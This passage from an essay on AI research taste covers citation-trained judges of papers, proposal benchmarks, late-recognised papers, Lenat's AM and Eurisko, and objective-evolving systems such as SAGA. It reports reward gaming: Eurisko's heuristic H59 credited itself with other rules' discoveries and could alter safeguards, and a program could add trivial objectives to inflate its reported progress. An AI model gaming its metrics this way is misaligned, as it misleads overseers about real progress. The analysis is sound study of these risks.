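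Someone also has to choose which problems deserve attention. Erdős, Valiant and Riemann each did so before anyone could prove the answer, and others came to agree with them. AI can now solve such problems faster than mathematicians used to, so good new questions will matter more. A system could look for questions whose answers would help with problems that are already famous, which would partly extend the judgement of the people who chose those problems. It would have had more trouble arriving at Riemann's lecture on geometry, which was not an attempt to solve a famous problem. Riemann had offered three topics, and his examiner, Carl Friedrich Gauss, chose the third, geometry.

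## AI judges of research trained on citations

Gauss chose the subject of Riemann's lecture before the lecture existed. Such a choice takes research taste, the ability to judge which problems and ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. AI systems can now propose far more ideas than a laboratory can test, so a program that could judge them well would be very useful. One way to build such a program is to train a model on citations, treating them as a record of what scientists have found valuable.

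### Learning from 720,341 pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first released in March and since revised, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years. Their method works like this:

1. Take 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves) from the years up to 2024, and pair papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Label the one with more citations as the better paper. Keep a pair only if the gap is at least eight citations and at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.
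2. Show a language model the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers and have it reason in writing before it picks one. Reward it when it picks the more cited paper. After this training, the model is the judge.
3. Give a second model the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and have it write eight ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the share of comparisons an idea wins is its reward.

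In one example, the judge correctly preferred a paper about a training algorithm to one about generating training data. It reasoned that algorithms stay useful longer in a field where data methods change quickly.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent. Their best judge, which has 30 billion parameters, scored as follows:

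| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, new papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test. A version of the judge trained only on computer science also improved in other fields, rising from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics.

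A judge might do well just by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics. To check this, the team made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, subfield and three-month period, and another 245 pairs whose abstracts were very close in topic. Training still improved the scores of both main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the models had learned something beyond names, dates and topics.

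The evidence for the idea generator is weaker. Its ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time when three other language models judged which idea would be cited more. Nobody has carried out the ideas. As with the reward models of 2022, a rising score from one model is not enough to show that the ideas are getting better.

The labels also don't fully match the definition of impact. Suppose one paper gains 20 citations a year for five years and then none, while another gains one a year for thirty years and fifty a year after that. The second has more impact by the definition, but it trails until year 32. For the test on papers from 2025, Tong and colleagues counted citations up to 22 July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. Older papers have had longer to gather citations, but a language model's training data probably already includes information about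 their later success. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

A judge trained on labels other than citations learns a different standard. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas, each labelled by which idea had scored higher on a benchmark. The small model trained on these labels picked the higher-scoring idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. The small model may still be unable to judge whether the benchmark was worth improving on.

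### Proposals compared with what a community did next

Two studies from November 2026 measured taste without counting citations. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would propose the research that scientists went on to do. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had agents search it and write proposals. They compared these proposals with papers the same communities published between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

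The comparison has two parts. One measures how far a proposal and a paper cite the same earlier work. The other reduces each document to five items: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model then decides, item by item, whether a proposal and a paper agree. Rare agreements count for more, according to the formula

weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on this item)

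An item's weight is 1 if half of the papers have a match on it, and 4 if one in sixteen do. Agreeing on a research plan therefore counts for much more than agreeing on the type of contribution.

Human papers also differ a great deal from one another, so Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other and called the result the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26 per cent of that level in matching the literature and 18 per cent in matching the ideas. The human level for ideas is only about 12 per cent, so the proposals covered roughly 2 per cent of the weighted content of the papers. Agents found the problems and motivations of human papers much more often than their approaches and plans. Increasing the number of proposals up to 17-fold helped only a little.

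The human level is a demanding comparison because someone writing in August 2026 could respond to papers and events from earlier that year, while the agents' library ended the previous December. This probably explains part of the gap. But the four models released in 2026, which may have seen some of the papers in training, matched fewer ideas than the two older models (about 14 per cent of the human level, compared with 26 per cent).

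Agreement with the community is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet its proposals scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. A physicist with Einstein's interests in 1907 would have scored close to zero on a test of agreement with the community.

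### Forty-eight ideas that nobody else had

A proposal that matches no paper could be a bad idea or a good one that the community has overlooked. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues had eleven experienced reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the documents were matched pairs, each a proposal and a paper with overlapping ideas. The rest had no counterpart on the other side. The average scores out of 100 were:

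| Documents | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers matched by a proposal | 53 | 74 | 69 | 50 |
| Proposals that matched them | 45 | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| Papers with no matching proposal | 55 | 76 | 72 | 49 |
| Proposals with no matching paper | 45 | 61 | 47 | 38 |

The unmatched proposals did worst, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. For the typical proposal this seems right. Reviewers rated the contribution of matched and unmatched proposals almost equally, so they thought the unmatched ideas would be about as valuable if they worked. But they thought those ideas were less likely to work, and reviewers can spot an unworkable plan without a new standard. Prejudice against AI does not explain the gap well, because reviewers guessed that AI had written 86 per cent of the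 proposals in each group.

However, the reviewers were only forecasting success, and an unfamiliar method is harder to assess than a familiar one. The human papers also had an advantage, since researchers tend to publish the projects that worked and drop the others. Nobody has run the experiments in the unmatched proposals to check the reviewers' forecasts.

The review is even weaker evidence about rare exceptions. If one unmatched proposal in a thousand were a missed discovery, a sample of 48 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Even if it did, reviewers without the right standard would probably take the discovery for a dud, as the second engineer did with the lead detector.

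### Stable disagreements about what to do next

The other November study, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), does not treat any answer as correct. It gave eight models the goal and main results of a recent machine-learning paper and asked which of two next steps the project should take. One was a next step recommended in the paper, and the other was a plausible step from a similar paper. The study used 80 such choices, drawn from 19 papers, and showed each model the options in both orders.

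When shown the two options in both orders, models chose the authors' option both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of cases and the other option both times in 15 to 36 per cent. In the remaining cases, their answer changed with the order. When the researchers reworded the question, 67 to 80 per cent of the stable disagreements with the authors remained. On 24 of the 80 choices, at least four models firmly preferred the step that the authors had not recommended. In several of these shared disagreements, the models favoured larger scale or more general results.

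In a pilot with ten people, 61 per cent of answers matched the authors' choice, so that choice was not obvious to other humans. The models evidently have preferences of their own about research, but the study cannot show whether those preferences are better or worse than the authors'. Trehan and Chopra object to settling such questions by citations, because citations take years to arrive and reflect the visibility of an author or laboratory and the prestige of a journal as well as quality.

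### Papers that slept for a century

Historical data show how long the wait can be. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it gets few citations for many years and then suddenly gets a lot. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then measure how far the paper stayed below the line:

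B = sum over years of (line − citations) / max(1, citations)

The sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years and then gets ten in the next year. The line rises by one citation a year, so B is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9, or 45. If the paper gets 100 citations in that year instead, B is 450. If it gets ten citations after twenty years without any, B is 95.

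The highest score was 11,600, for Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, as did those of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on a method for summarising many measurements with a few. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide began to rise sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene and chemists began looking for ways to make it in bulk.

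Estimates of how common such papers are depend on the definition. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate that 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of later recognition at about one in a thousand for a paper with few or no citations in its first five years. Ke and colleagues found that delays vary continuously, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They argue that late recognition is therefore not exceptional, though extreme cases are rare.

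Only 1.3 papers in 10,000 are recognised late, so an AI judge that got every one of them wrong would lose only about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy and could still score 83 per cent.

Scientists sometimes appreciate a sleeping beauty long before they cite it often. One of the top fifteen is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, whose citations began to rise sharply in 1994. Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and physicists argued about the paper for decades. It had few citations before then because few people worked on the question.

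Most of the other papers seem to have been recognised when a new use for them appeared, rather than a new standard for judging them. For about 80 per cent of the top thousand, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. In 1977, for instance, Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a karate club, and some thirty years later researchers studying networks of all kinds adopted his data as a standard test case. Biologists call it exaptation when a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. A chemist in 1958 could have recognised a good way to make graphite oxide, but could hardly have known how much demand for it there would be.

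### Novel papers, editors and grant panels

Unusual papers tend to gather citations slowly at first, even when they succeed within a few years. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied about a million articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals came from distant subjects. Only 11 per cent of articles made any new combination, and the top-scoring 1 per cent in each field counted as highly novel.

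Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most cited 1 per cent, which raises the chance from about 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. In the first three years, though, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited) was 18 per cent lower.

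The 2025 papers used to test the AI judge were all less than two years old when the team counted their citations. If the pattern of 2001 still holds, the labels favoured conventional papers at that age, so a judge that correctly rated a highly novel paper as promising would sometimes have scored lower for it.

Human judges make comparable mistakes. In a study published in 2015, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Journals eventually published 808 of them. The editors chose well on average, since the manuscripts they rejected without review went on to get fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 that became most cited, 12 of them without review.

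In an experiment reported in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned grant proposals at a leading university to expert evaluators and collected 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the low scores can't be explained by evaluators choosing proposals they were inclined to dislike. But the experiment does not show that the novel proposals deserved higher scores, since a low score may be correct for an idea that is likely to fail.

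The evidence on how journals treat novelty is mixed. *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, reports that editors took longer over more novel papers. But in 2022 Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that, among submissions to 49 journals, the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Conventional references helped even more. The journals seem to have favoured new combinations that came with plenty of familiar material.

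All of these studies except the grant experiment and the study of handling times use citations or editors' judgement to decide which papers were good. They can show that early citations disagree with later ones, but they cannot count the papers that deserved attention and never got it, or the projects that a panel turned down and nobody carried out. An AI judge trained on published work learns from work that has already been selected in these ways.

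### More citations and fewer topics

If many laboratories choose their projects with similar judges, they may end up working on the same things. There is some evidence that earlier AI tools narrowed research. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, mostly to analyse data with older machine-learning methods.

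To measure the range of topics, the team mapped titles and abstracts by similarity, as in the Picbreeder experiment with an AI model. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to the farthest paper in it. For papers that used AI, this distance was typically 4.63 per cent shorter. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields. A single outlying paper can determine this distance, but a second measure, of how evenly papers were spread over topics, also showed narrowing.

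Meanwhile, individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on a popular topic without building on one another's results. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

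They say that they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences, and 4.63 per cent is a small change. AI can also widen research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, which gave scientists a new reason to study those proteins.

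An AI judge trained on citations would probably favour papers that use AI, because they get about twice as many citations a year as papers that do not. If laboratories then chose projects by its ratings, the resulting papers would cite one another, and those citations would be used to train the next judge. No one has yet measured this feedback loop, but a laboratory could reduce the risk by reserving part of its budget for ideas the judge rates poorly.

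### Testing a judge on late recognition

The results on papers from 2025 are good evidence that a model can learn which ideas a community will soon value, which is useful to anyone choosing among hundreds of ordinary proposals. They do not show that the model could anticipate a change in what the community values, because the community's standards hardly change over 19 months.

Sleeping beauties would make a harder test, and the data already exist. *SciSciNet*, an open collection of data about science, includes the score B for 52.7 million articles, along with the year in which each woke. The test could work as follows:

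1. Choose papers that slept for at least twenty years and then became highly cited.
2. Pair each with a paper from the same field and year that had equally few citations during those twenty years and never woke.
3. Train a judge only on text and citations from before the awakening.
4. Ask which paper of each pair will matter more in the long run.

The two papers in each pair have the same number of early citations, so the judge cannot use those to choose between them. With 100 pairs in a fixed order, a judge that guesses will get 60 or more right about 3 per cent of the time, so a score well above 60 would be evidence of foresight. The third step is the hardest, because later knowledge can leak into the training text, as it seems to have done with Talkie. For example, a single sentence about graphene would reveal the value of the 1958 recipe.

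Even an accurate judge would pick out mostly the wrong papers, because sleeping beauties are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 83 per cent of sleeping beauties and 83 per cent of other papers. Among 100,000 neglected papers there would be about 100 sleeping beauties, and the judge would pick out about 83 of them together with nearly 17,000 papers that never wake. A laboratory would have to look at about 200 of the selected papers to find one sleeping beauty. It might be worth reading 200 papers for that, but not running 200 research projects.

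Success would also not prove that the judge had anticipated a new standard, since most sleeping beauties seem to have needed only a new use. A stricter test would use theories that scientists rejected for a reason they later stopped accepting, such as the rule against unobservable things. For example, the judge would have to favour the wave theory of light after reading only authors from before 1818. Its written reasoning would matter as much as its choice. If it argued that the theory might make correct predictions, it would be applying a test that Huygens had already stated in 1690. To show that it had anticipated a new standard, it would need to defend the theory by one that none of those authors had used and that scientists later accepted.

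## Programs that rewrite their own objectives

An evaluation model trained on citations applies the same standard until somebody retrains it. A few programs, going back to the 1970s, revise their own measures of worth while they run. If such a program can learn to rate highly something its designer never thought of, it might keep a discovery that a fixed evaluation function would discard.

### From sets to prime numbers

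For his doctoral thesis at Stanford, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics with no theorem to prove and no point at which it would have succeeded (Lenat, 1976). It began with 115 concepts, most of them about sets, and roughly 250 hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics. Each concept had about 25 slots for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, most of them empty. AM filled these in, and sometimes created new concepts in the process, with empty slots of their own.

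To choose what to do next, AM kept an agenda, a list of possible tasks with reasons for doing each of them. The heuristic that proposed a task also rated its reasons, using a small formula that Lenat had written for it. AM then worked out a priority for the task:

priority = (√(sum of squared ratings) ÷ 1,000) × (0.2 × worth of action + 0.3 × worth of slot + 0.5 × worth of concept)

Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of prime numbers. If the task has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, the first bracket comes to 0.648. The action is worth 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, so the second bracket is 630 and the priority is 408. AM always took the highest-priority task and gave it a time limit in proportion to its priority, which here would be about 41 seconds. Lenat had no theory behind the formula. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, AM's performance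 got noticeably worse but did not collapse.

The route to prime numbers had five main steps:

1. AM tested whether randomly chosen sets were equal, and they almost never were. One heuristic responds to rare success by loosening the definition, so AM relaxed "equal" to "the same size".
2. Another operation looks for a standard form, such that two sets are the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. Replacing every member of a set with the same token achieves this, so a cat, a dog and a hat become X, X, X. These collections of identical tokens served as whole numbers.
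3. AM built up arithmetic from operations on sets. It arrived at multiplication in four different ways, and the coincidence raised multiplication's worth.
4. A heuristic recommends studying the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to divisors.
5. A further heuristic recommends extreme cases, so AM looked at numbers with very few divisors.

AM found that numbers with three divisors were all squares, such as 49 (divisible by 1, 7 and 49), and that their square roots all had exactly two divisors. It put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the worth of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user told it to call them primes. AM then conjectured that every number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, though it could not prove anything.

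At the other extreme, AM kept returning to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat was unhappy about this, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. An evaluation function that copied his taste would have dropped these numbers, but AM had several reasons for continuing, and it found a regularity in how they factorise. Lenat then developed a small theory about them, and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

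### Why AM stalled

AM created about 200 concepts. Lenat thought a mathematician might reasonably have explored 130 of them, but he called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". He considered about two dozen significant. The quality fell as AM moved away from its starting concepts. AM could raise or lower a concept's worth, but it could not write good heuristics for the concepts it had formed, so it had to explore numbers with rules meant for objects of any kind. Lenat concluded that heuristics are mostly compiled hindsight, which makes them hard to write for a subject nobody has explored yet.

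In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned how much AM had done. They argued that the tidy general account in Lenat's thesis did not match the details of the program, and that some discoveries relied on special-purpose parts that he explained poorly. One of their examples was the step to numbers. AM started with the operation for finding a standard form and heuristics for using it, which seem to have had little other use. Lenat had warned in the thesis against adding a rule that leads to only one discovery, since such a rule encodes the answer. The criticism does not apply to AM's discovery of numbers with many divisors, which Lenat had not expected, but it weakens the claim that a few hundred general rules were enough.

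Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced AM's limit to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. A year earlier, in *EURISKO*, Lenat had also attributed AM's success to the close relationship between mathematics and the programming language Lisp. AM defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp code, and small random changes to short definitions in Lisp often make mathematical sense. The code for "a set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Changing "set" to "list" in that code produces another sensible concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes produced good concepts less often.

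Lenat admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his explanation from the same runs it explains. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was less critical, and noted that nobody even tried to explain the results of most AI projects of the time. Lenat's explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would have required running something like AM's heuristics in a language poorly suited to mathematics.

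### A rule that took credit for other rules' finds

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its own heuristics as concepts, each with slots and a worth between 0 and 1,000, so heuristics could rate and rewrite one another. The early results were terrible, because each heuristic was a large block of code and most changes broke it. Lenat then split the heuristics into many small labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines of code to three, Eurisko began to produce useful new heuristics.

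Eurisko could learn from a bad revision. In one case, it changed "and" to "or" in a heuristic that applied only when several conditions held together. The new version was no better, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept two.

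Eurisko's best-known success was in a game called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Lenat gave the program a fleet design with twenty large ships, close to what the game's own designers had calculated to be best. Eurisko simulated battles between altered fleets, derived design rules that would have favoured the winner, and used them to guide its next designs. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, its opponent began with about 20 ships and had 15 left after the first exchange of fire, while Eurisko had 81 left.

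Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet of fast ships without armour. Lenat accepted that Eurisko had mainly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

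Lenat also judged the heuristics himself. After every twelve hours or so of running, he removed those he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited 60 per cent of the 1981 victory to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat at first couldn't see why, but then found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and could alter any safeguard. Lenat eventually blocked their access to a small part of the code.

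Eurisko could rewrite the rules that guided its search, but it still scored fleets by whether they won simulated battles. Lenat recognised that relying on a simulator limits what a program can discover. One that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics, he wrote, may arrive at Newton's laws or Lagrange's version of them, "but not Einstein's". In elementary mathematics, where there were no battles to simulate, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics.

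### New objectives for an antibiotic

Language models have made it much easier for a program to write new objectives. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) present SAGA, a system with two loops. In the outer loop, one agent analyses the latest results, another proposes new objectives, and a third turns them into code that scores every candidate. The inner loop then searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives. In "autopilot" mode the outer loop runs by itself. In "semi-pilot" mode scientists comment on the analysis, and in "co-pilot" mode they also help choose the objectives.

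One of SAGA's tasks was to design an antibiotic against *E. coli*. It began with two objectives, high predicted activity against the bacteria and low predicted toxicity, and a constraint to avoid the chemical frameworks of existing antibiotics. When Du and colleagues ran only the inner loop with these objectives, it found molecules that scored very well for activity but made poor drugs.

In autopilot mode, the analysing agent found that drug-likeness fell as predicted activity rose. Drug-likeness is a standard score that compares a molecule's size, solubility and similar properties with those of existing medicines. The agent also found that many of the best-scoring molecules contained phenols, morpholines or primary amines, chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. In response, the planning agent added an objective for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness. The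 next molecules scored well on both activity and drug-likeness.

In co-pilot mode, chemists pointed out that many molecules would be hard to make, and SAGA took this into account. In the early rounds of semi-pilot mode, SAGA put off strict chemical requirements and gave more weight to activity. This was probably sensible, since several competing systems produced reasonable molecules that had no effect on bacteria.

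Du and colleagues made the 28 highest-ranked molecules and tested them in the laboratory. Four of them stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to get through. Only one of the four, compound 8, did little harm to two types of human cell at its effective dose. Its similarity score against known antibiotics is 0.28, and researchers usually count anything below 0.4 as new. Compound 8 is too weak to be a medicine, but the normal aim at this stage is to find a starting point of this kind.

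These results show that SAGA can produce a real lead, but not that changing the objectives was responsible, because all 28 molecules came from SAGA and none from the version with fixed objectives. The computer comparison also favours SAGA, because Du and colleagues scored the molecules on activity, safety, novelty, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, but the fixed version did not have the last two among its objectives. A medicinal chemist would have included both from the beginning. A harder test would compare SAGA with a fixed search that used all five.

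A second laboratory test bears on whether SAGA's new objective was better, which the antibiotic results leave open. SAGA designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, to attach to PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment. Du and colleagues tested 24 of them, and three attached. SAGA's new objective, a combined score, ranked these three statistically significantly higher than the others (p = 0.03), whereas none of the individual measures did. With only three successes, this is weak evidence.

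In all these cases, SAGA added something that specialists already knew how to value. When designing a chemical plant to separate butanol from water, it began with the purity of the product as its only objective. That objective does not penalise equipment that does nothing, and SAGA added objectives for cost and complexity, which any chemical engineer could have suggested. SAGA is therefore good evidence that a program can repair a known proxy objective and save people much trial and error, but none of its new objectives seems to have been a standard that the relevant scientists lacked.

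### Forty-two objectives and a vote

SAGA changes its set of objectives from one round to the next, so a badly chosen objective can misdirect a whole round. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) keep all the objectives that a language model has proposed and decide by a vote among them. They used the method to look for fast solvers for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the solver has to find values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000, but testing on large puzzles takes a lot of computation, so it is hard to know which early results to trust.

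The search produced 414 solvers and 42 objectives. Each objective ranks all the solvers, and the system measures how far any two rankings agree:

agreement = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite orders

With four solvers there are six pairs. Two objectives that order five pairs alike and one pair differently have an agreement of 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. Each objective then gets a weight:

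weight = median agreement with the other objectives × 0.9^(age in rounds)

An objective's weight is zero if its median agreement is negative. An objective that is two rounds old and has a median agreement of 0.67 has a weight of 0.67 × 0.81, or about 0.54. A solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks. A separate meta-agent periodically reviews the objectives and can scale their weights up or down.

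The leading solver from this search was much faster than a carefully tuned version of the one it started from. On puzzles with 1,810 variables, it typically needed about 125,000 steps, while the tuned version needed 3.1 million. With 2,560 variables, it needed about 655,000, while the tuned version had failed to solve half of the puzzles after 25 million.

Zhang and colleagues also ran searches in which the objective never changed. They compared all the searches by the largest puzzles the resulting solvers could usually solve within the time limit. The starting solver for each search could manage 453 variables.

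| How the search scored solvers | New solvers tried | Largest puzzles usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the meta-agent | 166 | 1,280 |
| Voting, without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
| One fixed objective from an expert, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| One fixed objective from an expert, second run | 166 | 640 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 62 | 453 |

The best and second-worst results in the table came from the same fixed objective, so luck matters a great deal, and one run of each voting method is not enough to tell which is better. The first expert run also produced the fastest solver in the study, which needed 68,000 steps on puzzles with 1,810 variables. One weakness of the expert objective was that it estimated performance on large puzzles from results on small ones. It gave second place to a solver that nobody had tried on more than 320 variables, while the vote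 ranked that solver 172nd.

Voting therefore gives some protection against one bad objective, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish an informed majority from an echo chamber. All 42 objectives came from the same language model, and many measured similar things.

### What judges a new objective

A program that chooses between objectives needs a way to tell which is better. If it uses another objective for this, that objective needs justifying too, and so on without end. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about optimising the objective itself, which they say only moves the problem of specification and gaming up one level.

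Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies SAGA as bilevel optimisation, in which one search chooses the settings for another. When tuning a machine-learning model, for example, the inner search trains the model on one set of data, and the outer search chooses the settings that give the best results on a second set, the validation data. This works because the outer search has its own score, which stays the same. If SAGA is a problem of the same form, its outer search also needs a fixed score of its own.

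If the outer standard is fixed, the whole system, including its changes of objective, is still a search with a fixed evaluation function, and it can miss discoveries in the same way. The extra level can still help, because the outer test can be slower, more resource-intensive and closer to what people want than any test the inner loop could run thousands of times.

In practice, these systems stop the regress with something the program does not choose. In SAGA, this is mainly the scientists' description of the task, which guides the planning agent. The program can adopt any objective that serves the stated goal, including one that replaces part of the original instructions. For example, SAGA's task of designing magnets with a secure supply chain began with a standard index of how concentrated the supply of each element is. In the third round, the semi-pilot version introduced a direct penalty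 for rare-earth elements, which may serve the purpose better. But results that are valuable for other purposes do not count toward the goal. If SAGA designed a molecule that was useless against bacteria but would make an excellent dye, its outer loop would have no basis for keeping it.

Experiments can overturn an objective even when every scientist on the project believes in it. If molecules with high predicted activity keep failing in lab tests, the team has good reason to stop trusting the prediction. Du and colleagues tested their compounds only after SAGA had designed them, so the results could not change its objectives during the run, though a later version could feed such results back into the objectives. Experiments are limited by what people measure. A growth test, for example, shows whether bacteria grew but would miss other interesting effects of a compound. A simulator is more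 limited still, because all its results follow from rules that somebody wrote.

Human approval is the most flexible of these checks, since a person can look at a strange result and change her mind about what is worth having. This nearly happened with SAGA's nanobodies. A nanobody normally grips its target with a loose loop, and scientists noticed that this part of the designs looked unstable. SAGA suggested allowing it to form a spiral instead, and one of the three successful designs has a spiral there, according to a computer prediction of its structure. The scientists could readily accept the spiral because they already valued stability. But relying on approval can also work against good results. In his sessions with Eurisko, Lenat rewarded the heuristics he understood and liked, so a good heuristic he did not understand was less likely to survive.

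A new standard has the least chance of being adopted when the existing objectives agree with one another. In the example of three theories, suppose a program has nine objectives that measure accuracy in slightly different ways, and someone adds a tenth that counts the phenomena a theory explains. The nine agree with one another and mostly disagree with the tenth. The tenth's median agreement is therefore negative, its weight is zero, and theory C stays in last place. The meta-agent cannot raise that weight, because it can only multiply it. The vote does allow gradual change, in which each new objective resembles the previous ones. In the logic-puzzle study, the objectives moved from predicting performance on large puzzles to rewarding solvers that had actually solved them.

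A program could use several of these checks without making any of them final, much as Laudan thought scientists revise their theories, methods and aims in light of one another. For example, when the vote and the laboratory result conflicted, the program could refer the case to a person. None of the systems here goes that far. Even Zhang and colleagues, who study changing the objective, compared their searches by one fixed measure they chose by hand.

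### Objectives that are easy to satisfy

A program that can change its objectives too freely may choose ones that are easy to meet, and can even write ones that its present results already satisfy. Suppose a program reports its average progress across its objectives, and is 20 per cent of the way to meeting each of three hard ones. If it adds seven trivial objectives and meets them all, its average rises from 20 to 76 per cent, although it has made no further progress on the hard ones.

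AM did something similar without being able to rewrite its rules. Its only objective was to work on tasks with high priority. It once combined the concept of an empty set with one concept after another, got the empty set each time, and gave the next such task a high priority. Lenat added a heuristic that steered AM away from very regular results. He had to be careful with it, because another heuristic favoured staying on the current topic, and a real line of research can also look repetitive for a while.

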